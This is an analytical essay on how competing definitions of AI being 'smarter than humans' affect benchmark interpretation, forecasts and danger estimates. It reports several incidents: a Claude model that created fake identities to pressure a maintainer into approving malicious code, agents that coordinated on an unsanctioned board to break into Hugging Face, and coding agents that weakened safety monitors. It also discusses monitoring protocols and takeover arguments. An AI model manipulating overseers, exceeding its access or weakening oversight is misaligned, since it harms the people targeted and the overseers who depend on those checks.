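If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the first principal component explains 4.6/10, or 46%, of the variance in scores, compared with 10% if the tests are unrelated. In people, the share is typically 40–60%. The general factors (g) found in separately designed sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95, and g strongly predicts how well people do at school and at work.

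Krakauer separates this statistical regularity from the claim that a single capacity in the brain causes it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise if each test drew on a sample of many small, independent processes, because any two samples would overlap. Others think abilities help each other develop, as reading and vocabulary do. On either account, g summarises a person's abilities without causing them.

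If g reflects one capacity that produces all the others, a machine with that capacity would have the others too. If g comes from overlapping processes or from the way children grow up, the abilities might not rise together at all in a machine with a different design and training. They didn't in AlphaGo, which could only play Go.

Language models' abilities may be more closely linked than AlphaGo's, and in one respect more closely than people's. Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, so mastering language brings a wide range of other abilities with it.

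### The general factor in AI benchmarks

Several researchers have repeated Spearman's exercise on AI models, using benchmarks as the tests. Kearns describes two early attempts, one by Burnell and others and one by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers more recent models, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the scores behind an index that combines 39 benchmarks.

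| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and others, 2023 | 29 | A broad set of language tasks | Three factors, the largest explaining 33% of the shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 benchmarks | A general factor explains 66% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 benchmarks | One factor explains 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, 2026 | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor explains 75% |
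| *AGC-Bench*, 2026 | 83 | 6 kinds of creative work | One factor explains 81.5% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | One factor explains about half |

Most of these shares are higher than the human figure. Models rank in much the same order even on benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category.

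The analyses still differ in how many factors they find. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble a set that covers most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set, much as children need different tests from adults.

Some of the general factor, but not all of it, comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across a sample that includes models from both years. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. After Krakauer removed this trend, the general factor still explained 77% of the variation.

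Shared scale and shared training are harder to rule out. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text and know which benchmarks customers look at. Suppose that practice at law doesn't help a model with chemistry, and practice at chemistry doesn't help it with law. If one company spends $10 million on each subject and a rival spends $1 million on each, the first company's model will still be better at both. Across many such companies, law and chemistry scores would correlate almost perfectly.

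Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation, in which developers have to work on each improvement separately. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability underlies all the scores, and raising it improves them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same under either explanation. Epoch AI found one small piece of evidence for the contingent explanation, a second factor that combines strength at multi-step computer tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The factor is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. It suggests that Anthropic improved the abilities it worked on without automatically improving mathematics, although the factor was only borderline significant.

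Krakauer argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. The general factor explained 92% of the variation among models from the year to March 2024 and 77% among those from the following six months, but each group contained only seven models. Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, but this is probably mostly a result of the calculation, not a sign that models gain at one kind of task at the expense of another. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so removing it leaves roughly how far each score lies above or below the model's own average. Those five differences must sum to about zero, so their average correlation would be about −0.25 even without any trade-off, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

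A larger problem is that a general factor ranks AI models against one another, not against people. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 in judgement, while human experts score 50 in both. The models' scores correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variation, yet two of the models are ahead of the experts in mathematics and all three are far behind in judgement. A strong general factor therefore doesn't guarantee that abilities will pass the human level at around the same time, which they must do for the choice of definition to affect only the date.

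A single scale of intelligence also can't rank people against models, because which of them scores higher depends on the test. Most adults solve nearly all the simple visual puzzles in tests like ARC-AGI-1 but do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions. For years, many models did well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

### Research judgement

The evidence of unevenness includes two tests of judgement that point in opposite directions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

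The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 attempts out of 20, so Fable 5 was at the edge of the range expected from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at other work but scored near chance, so that strength evidently didn't guarantee a good score here. The test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

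TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Before the discussions, the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared AI with human experts using results rather than opinions. A model received a fixed research problem in AI development and designed a series of experiments, while a separate AI wrote the code so programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The human baseline was the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks, with 24 experts taking part in all. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' score with less than half the computing (a ratio of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much.

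The difference is most likely due to feedback. In TasteVal, a model can see an idea fail and try another, whereas in TASTE it has to judge proposals that nobody has tried. Choosing a good problem may also be a different skill from designing experiments for a problem someone else chose. If so, AI is already ahead in research judgement when it can check its ideas as it works, but behind when it has to judge them without that feedback.

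Models show a similar gap in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but it fits Hong's result.

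| Task | Human comparison | When AI was ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing strangers' minds by text | Champion debaters | Trials from October 2025 to May 2026 |
| Learning simple games | Median player who finished | September 2026 |
| Solving famous open problems | Everyone who had tried | Autumn 2026 |
| Designing experiments | Best expert attempt per task | By October 2026 |
| Choosing between research proposals | Experienced researchers | Not by August 2026 |
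| Real tasks at Epoch AI | An employee | Not by November 2026 |

For a few months in 2026, whether AI counted as smarter than humans depended on which of the three definitions was used. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models in the trials where AI out-persuaded champion debaters, but in March it scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. By the end of the year the best systems were ahead on all three measures, so the choice among these definitions had mostly affected when AI counted as smarter, by less than a year. However, the human baselines differ greatly between the measures, and the last two rows show that someone who defines "smarter" by judgement could still reasonably say that AI is not smarter than humans.

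### Astra and the tests of AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", and in an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that OpenAI made no official declaration and that Brockman called AGI more of a mission or spiritual concept. On 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." According to Forrester, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

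The AGI Society, which supports research on general intelligence, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a test or a threshold, so it compared Astra's results with tests researchers had already proposed. Astra had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-3 and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath's research-level problems, where OpenAI reported 97.6%. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions.

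For other tests, the society had no information about Astra itself. Its entries for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, rely on earlier GPT models. The list also includes the Coffee Test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. A language model can't attempt this without a robot.

The society also points out that a more capable internal model found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, while Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The persuasion trials ended before Astra came out. So "AI can do all these things" may be true even if no single system has shown that it can do them all. Whether that matters depends on the claim. A company can use several systems together, but Brockman and Huang were talking about a single system.

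### The ten tasks

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Using an entirely separate system for each task would not count, although developers may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost.

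| Task | Closest result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | No direct test among Astra's main results |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | No direct test |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | No direct test |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's simple games |
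| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | No direct test |
| Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a different test of computer work |
| Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | No direct test |
| Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar | No direct test |
| Make a Nobel-level discovery with little human help | Solutions to famous mathematical problems, some with months of human guidance |
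| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Computer-checked versions of AI's own proofs |

AI has not officially passed any of these tasks, because a panel of judges has yet to rule. Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them, in a post reproduced in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. But most of the blanks in the table mark tasks that have had no suitable trial, rather than tasks AI has failed. The rules allow for this, because the test is whether a task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built the system.

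The game and proof tasks look closest to being passed. For the proofs, the bet requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics, so converting an AI's own work isn't quite enough. The Nobel-level task depends on whether the judges count a proof as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery.

A system must complete eight of the ten tasks to win, so one that did everything except the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks would lose with seven. It therefore has to do at least one thing that almost no human can. Marcus and Brundage themselves describe only four of the ten as tasks one might expect of an ordinary adult, which supports Forrester's complaint that the list partly tests for superintelligence. The list is too hard as a test of whether AI is smarter than most humans, but it is a reasonable test of whether one system can match the best humans across very different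 kinds of work.

### Moving the goalposts

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI and then answered Huang with the ten tasks. The dates don't support this accusation well. Marcus and Brundage published the ten tasks ten months before the ten-domain definition and 20 months before Astra. In August, the definition's website had no score for any model later than GPT-5, so Marcus wasn't switching tests after a published pass. But he did pick the harder of two tests he had endorsed.

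There are better examples to support the general accusation that critics raise the standard every time a machine reaches it. Scientific American recounts that chess was a symbol of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then it suddenly mattered much less. The article also cites a friend of the writer, who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. If critics do keep raising the standard, no machine can ever meet it, and we learn nothing about a machine from its failure to do so.

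The critics' defence depends on the general factor, the tendency of people who are good at one mental task to be good at others. This tendency made chess a reasonable sign of intelligence in people. Deep Blue could beat the world champion but do nothing else, which showed that the sign didn't work for machines, so the critics dropped the test in response to evidence. When a system passes any test, it is fair to ask whether it can also do the other things that people who pass can do, and to look for a better test if it can't.

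ARC Prize's puzzles are a good example of legitimate revision. The foundation has replaced its test repeatedly, but Chollet's definition has stayed the same since 2019. Before anyone came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation warned that such a score would not prove AGI. Revision looks more like evasion when the objection to a test appears only after a machine passes it, when the replacement would exclude most people, or when the critic can't name any result that would change their mind.

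Enthusiasts can also change the standard for AI, by making it easier to meet. Musser observes that researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to remove it. As Bauschard says, Brockman's claim that an era has begun is hard to falsify. Anyone who dismisses TASTE because the experts disagreed should also be willing to question the tests that AI has passed.

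Scientific American also objects that AI looks uneven only because people have made themselves the standard. Humans reason flexibly, but their skulls limit how much they can remember, so they are uneven by a machine's standard too. This is a good reason not to require AI to match people at everything before calling it intelligent. It does less to support the unqualified claim that AI is smarter than humans, since that claim invites a comparison on the things humans do well.

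Marcus and Brundage made evasion harder by fixing the tasks, the deadline and the stakes in advance, but they later changed the mathematics task. It originally covered arbitrary proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they publicly restricted it to proofs that build on results already in formal libraries, which made the task easier for AI.

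## How the definition changes estimates of danger and timing

An AI system's ability to beat people at a test causes harm only if the system, or someone using it, reaches a victim and isn't stopped in time. The requirements for this differ so much between persuasion, problem-solving and learning that people who define "smarter" differently will watch for different dangers and expect them at different times.

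### From winning arguments to manipulation

An AI trying to swing an election would need voters to talk to it, change their minds and stay persuaded until polling day. The trials against champion debaters are good evidence that AI can change minds. But everyone in those trials had agreed to listen, and most of the effect faded within months.

Suppose a candidate leads by 20,000 votes in an election with a million voters, and one conversation with an AI makes 4 voters in 100 switch sides. Each switch narrows the gap by two votes, so the AI needs about 10,000 switches, or 250,000 conversations. It could easily hold that many, but getting a quarter of the electorate to take part would be much harder.

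Manipulating staff requires persuading far fewer people. If an AI is trying to get a password and has a 4% chance of persuading each of 100 employees, it has a 98% chance of persuading at least one. Real employees would probably be warier, and some would report the attempt. Employers can also require two particular people to approve every request, so that persuading one is not enough. If the AI can try 50 such pairs, its chance falls to about 8%.

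The most worrying targets are the people who oversee AI systems or approve their work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the real maintainer of a software project on GitHub into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. The pressure presumably came from seeming to be several people, a skill that debating contests don't measure.

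AI researchers were already worried about manipulation in late 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of those who answered a question about future dangers, 79% thought that manipulation of large-scale public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The answers don't show whether respondents chose "extreme" because a danger seemed likely or because it seemed disastrous.

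### From solving problems to attacks

A cyberattacker has to find a flaw in some software, write code that exploits it, reach a computer that has the flaw, and do damage before the defenders react. AI is well suited to finding flaws because the attacker can quickly check whether an attack works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and that it restricted Astra to more secure research environments.

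OpenAI's agents had already carried out a real attack in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated the incident in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. So agents can exploit a flaw to break into a system without anyone asking them to, and without any wish to cause harm.

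Building and using weapons involves physical steps that thinking alone can't complete. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists. But when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, nobody is known to have fallen ill, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. (Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 did kill more than a dozen people.) A group like this might gain more from an AI that could explain the group's mistakes than from one that could invent a new weapon. If so, an AI could be dangerous in this area once it matched a competent specialist, long before it surpassed the best ones.

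### AI that speeds up AI research

Companies that build AI want it to help with their research. They give it code, computers and instructions, so it doesn't have to break in or deceive anyone. The harm would be indirect, because as AI did more of the research, new models would arrive sooner, and one might be dangerous before anyone had worked out how to control it. This is a gradual version of Good's intelligence explosion. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a similar argument roughly even odds of being right. In that argument, AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years.

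In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead measures the share of research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

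| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finished unaided | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| OpenAI tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents finished unaided | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Anthropic research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% in February | 26% in August |

OpenAI's figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that those choices may have changed. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If tasks were split evenly between the two, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 80% of tasks, the rate would rise to 68% even if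 agents had not improved at either. The mix may equally have shifted toward tasks at which agents succeed less often, since OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

The part of a job that isn't automated limits how much faster the whole job can go. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time, and the other 74% took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Even if Claude led 90% of the work, the research would go at most ten times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, with computing power as another.

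The measured speed-up at Anthropic is larger than 1.35. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it used to (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, which may explain much of the gap between 1.35 and 1.9.

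However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three of four measures of capability, but links it to the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. A single invention like that can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

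People were still supplying most of the important ideas. In interviews described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers criticised the agents' judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra had come from humans. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's lead in ideas would last. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to.

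This path can be dangerous even if AI does only part of the research. In May, METR (2026) criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports for overlooking the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research well before it could do all of it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low.

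In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described the dangers of faster progress and called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. Restricting a single model may not slow research much. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power used for one important kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

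### Why a fast learner can pass a safety test

A test at release measures what a system can do that day. If the system doesn't learn, the result is also a fair guide to what it can do next year, as long as people use it with the same tools. But a system that learns may be able to do much more after a few months of use.

Fast learning becomes dangerous when a system learns from its failed attempts to get past a defence. To do this, it needs many attempts, some sign of why each one failed, and memory that lasts between attempts. It also has to learn faster than the defenders.

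In a hypothetical test, two AI systems each attack a defence 50 times. One doesn't learn during the test and has a 0.0255% chance of success on every attempt. The other does learn, and its chance of success on attempt n is n in 100,000, so it rises from 0.001% on the first attempt to 0.05% on the last.

| | Chance of failing all 50 test attempts | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
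| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed system | 98.7% | 23% |
| Learner | 98.7% | 99.3% |

Both systems are almost certain to pass the test, so the result does not distinguish them. Testers can do better by letting a system practise for a while and measuring how fast it improves. They still have to guess how long the improvement will continue, and they can only test defences they have thought of.

Most current models are easier to manage than this learner because what they learn after release is stored in written notes, which a company can read, erase or include in new tests. But new settings can raise a model's ability without any learning, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, so a danger test run with the old settings might badly underestimate what the model can do.

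Agents can also learn from one another, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done on their message board. Testing one agent at a time would not have shown what hundreds could do together.

If companies can't tell from tests what a system will do later, they have to monitor it while it works. Such monitoring has been unreliable so far. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. In October OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

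### How the wording of a survey moves the date

Definitions affect forecasts of when AI will surpass people at least as much as they affect which dangers seem important. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts differed by 69 years, even though occupations consist of tasks and the answers should be close. Two earlier surveys had found similar gaps.

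| Year of survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2138 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which the forecast was 122 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but they suggest several reasons. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may have included physical work only when they thought about occupations. Others may have estimated when employers would replace people, although the question was only about when this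 would be feasible.

The form of the question also changed the estimates, even when the definition stayed the same. Some respondents gave the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. Others gave the chance that machines would do so by given years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about AI are over-represented.

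Lower standards can bring the forecast date forward. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median date respondents gave for a 50% chance was 2040. For a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined human-level machines as those able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Fixing the year keeps the list of jobs from changing as machines take over the old ones.

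All these forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to need another 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, but it took less than three. They also expected this to happen three years after machines could beat people at every task, although a person had already solved one of the seven prize problems.

Newer surveys separate some of the milestones that people tend to run together. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI by 2040 and, separately, about the timing of a "rapid AI progress" scenario. The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also surveyed 69 leading economists on how different speeds of AI progress would affect the economy.

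The economists' answers suggest that very capable AI could arrive long before human work ends. In 2025, 62.6% of US adults were working or looking for work. If AI progress is rapid, the economists' median forecast for 2050 is 55.0%, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. If it is slow, the forecast is 59.2%. That difference of about four points is small, though the forecasts for rapid progress range widely, from 45.5% at the 10th percentile to 61.0% at the 90th.

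None of these dates is a forecast of when AI will become dangerous. Some systems already find flaws in software or speed up AI research, possibly decades before any system can do every job. A government that planned its defences around the date of full automation would therefore probably start far too late.

### Intelligence or power

Yudkowsky and Soares share the assumption made so far that intelligence, under some definition, is the right thing to measure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI much better than humanity at prediction and steering would get its way even if it started with little more than an internet connection. It could earn money, hire people and break into computers, and it would look for another route if one was closed. They compare this to chess against a strong program, where a beginner can't predict the program's moves but can safely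 predict that it will win.

This argument holds only if the AI's goals conflict with human survival and the world is enough like chess that better thinking reliably wins. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the conflict because developers can't choose exactly which goals an AI ends up with after training. In chess both sides start with the same pieces, whereas an AI would start with far fewer resources than the world's governments. A strong chess program can give up its queen and still beat most amateurs, but it would lose to a careful beginner if it started with only a king and two pawns. So the disagreement is largely about how great a disadvantage superior intelligence can overcome.

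Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that AI had reached this level when they wrote. In a note to *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on their book's website, they acknowledge that AI systems' skills didn't yet seem general enough to beat the best people at the most visionary research.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but better knowledge, tools and institutions give them far more power. On this view, an AI system's power depends heavily on what people connect it to, and people can limit that power with permissions, audits and laws. In the debate about jobs, the Carnegie Endowment places Narayanan and Kapoor among "the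 patient" and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among "the alarmed".

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the testable prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. The closest evidence is the charity experiment, in which AI raised more than professional canvassers did. This counts only slightly against the prediction, because giving a few pence to charity is barely against the donor's interests.

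The events of July support both sides. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access nobody had given them, so the permissions people set don't fully determine what an AI can reach. But on 20 July, after OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, it shut down a service its training depended on. It also suspended one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. People could still turn the machines off, and the agents don't appear to have tried to stop them. An AI that did try to prevent a shutdown would be a better test of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

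A third group worries less about general superiority than about particular dangerous abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI needn't be general to be extremely useful, and the same reasoning applies to harm. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and forced English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. It couldn't reason, converse or learn. Its makers supplied the goal, and it exploited a flaw that experts at the NSA had found. An AI that can find such flaws gives criminals a skill most of them lack, even if it does everything else poorly.

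WannaCry also shows the limits of a narrow threat. A security researcher halted most of its spread by registering a web address that the program checked before it attacked. This simple fix worked because the program couldn't adapt. Narrow abilities are enough to cause serious damage, but a catastrophe that people couldn't stop or recover from would probably require a threat that adapts to their defences, unless the initial attack was devastating, as the release of an engineered virus could be. Learning speed therefore matters more to the worst outcomes than scores on simple games might lead people to expect.

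### What each definition detects and misses

| Definition of "smarter" | Status in December 2026 | Danger it points to | Danger it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins debates | Ahead of champion debaters by text, but level with them when length and speed are limited | Manipulation of voters, staff and overseers | Attacks that don't require anyone's agreement |
| Solves new problems | Ahead on many famous problems with checkable answers | Cyberattacks, weapons design and faster AI research | Manipulation, and abilities that develop after release |
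| Learns quickly | Ahead of the median player in simple games, with little evidence about learning over months | Adaptation to defences that nobody tested | Harmful skills that a system already has at release |
| Does the full range of human work | Behind a good employee on real office tasks | Mass unemployment and dependence on AI | A system with one dangerous ability and many weaknesses |

No row covers what a system will try to do. A model could be smarter than humans by all four definitions and still be harmless, if it has no harmful goals and nobody uses it for harm. The fourth definition is the least useful as a warning, because a system has to be good at nearly everything to meet it, and every danger in the other rows can arrive before then.

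### The same facts and opposite conclusions

Suppose Priya and Martin advise a government on whether AI is an urgent danger. They agree that AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, and that AI agents broke into Hugging Face. They also agree that the best models still fall short of a good employee and that people supply most of the ideas in AI research.

Priya defines "smarter" by problem-solving, so she concludes that AI has already passed people in the ability that matters most and the government should act at once. Martin, who defines it by the full range of human work, concludes that a system people can't yet trust with an office job is years away from threatening a country.

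Priya has to defend her inference that skill at problems with checkable answers carries over to real-world conflicts. A mathematician whose proof fails can try again without harm, but a failed attack may alert the victim. Unlike theorems, opponents also respond. The evidence for her inference is good in computing, where attackers can often test ideas privately first, but much weaker for weapons or politics.

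Martin's argument depends on the inference that an AI must be able to do a whole job before it can do serious harm. That is hard to defend after July, when agents with the weaknesses he describes carried out a real attack. He could make the more plausible claim that only a broadly capable system could cause a catastrophe. But he would then have to explain why people with bad intentions couldn't make up for a less capable system's weaknesses, and why faster AI research wouldn't soon remove them.

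Martin and Priya might still disagree if he adopted her definition. He could accept that AI is smarter than people and argue, with Narayanan and Kapoor, that it has little power without access, which people can withdraw. If AI agents sustained a break-in for weeks against alert defenders, that would be strong evidence against his argument. Priya would have to explain why if models this capable were widely used for several years and caused only incidents that people quickly contained.

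## Definitions in company safety policies, contracts and laws

A government might write a rule that takes effect when an AI system becomes capable enough. Such a rule needs more than a definition, as drink-driving laws show. Lawmakers worry about people who can't drive safely, but the police measure alcohol because it is easy to test. The limit includes a margin for error, so some drivers just over it could probably still drive well. Anyone over the limit must not drive. A capability threshold for AI likewise needs a stated ability, a test, a margin for error and a duty that applies once a system crosses the threshold.

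### One threshold from wording to safeguard

OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

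OpenAI tested Astra through a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI left a margin for error by acting without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the threshold.

OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model that involved tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.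 On 18 August, about two weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold.

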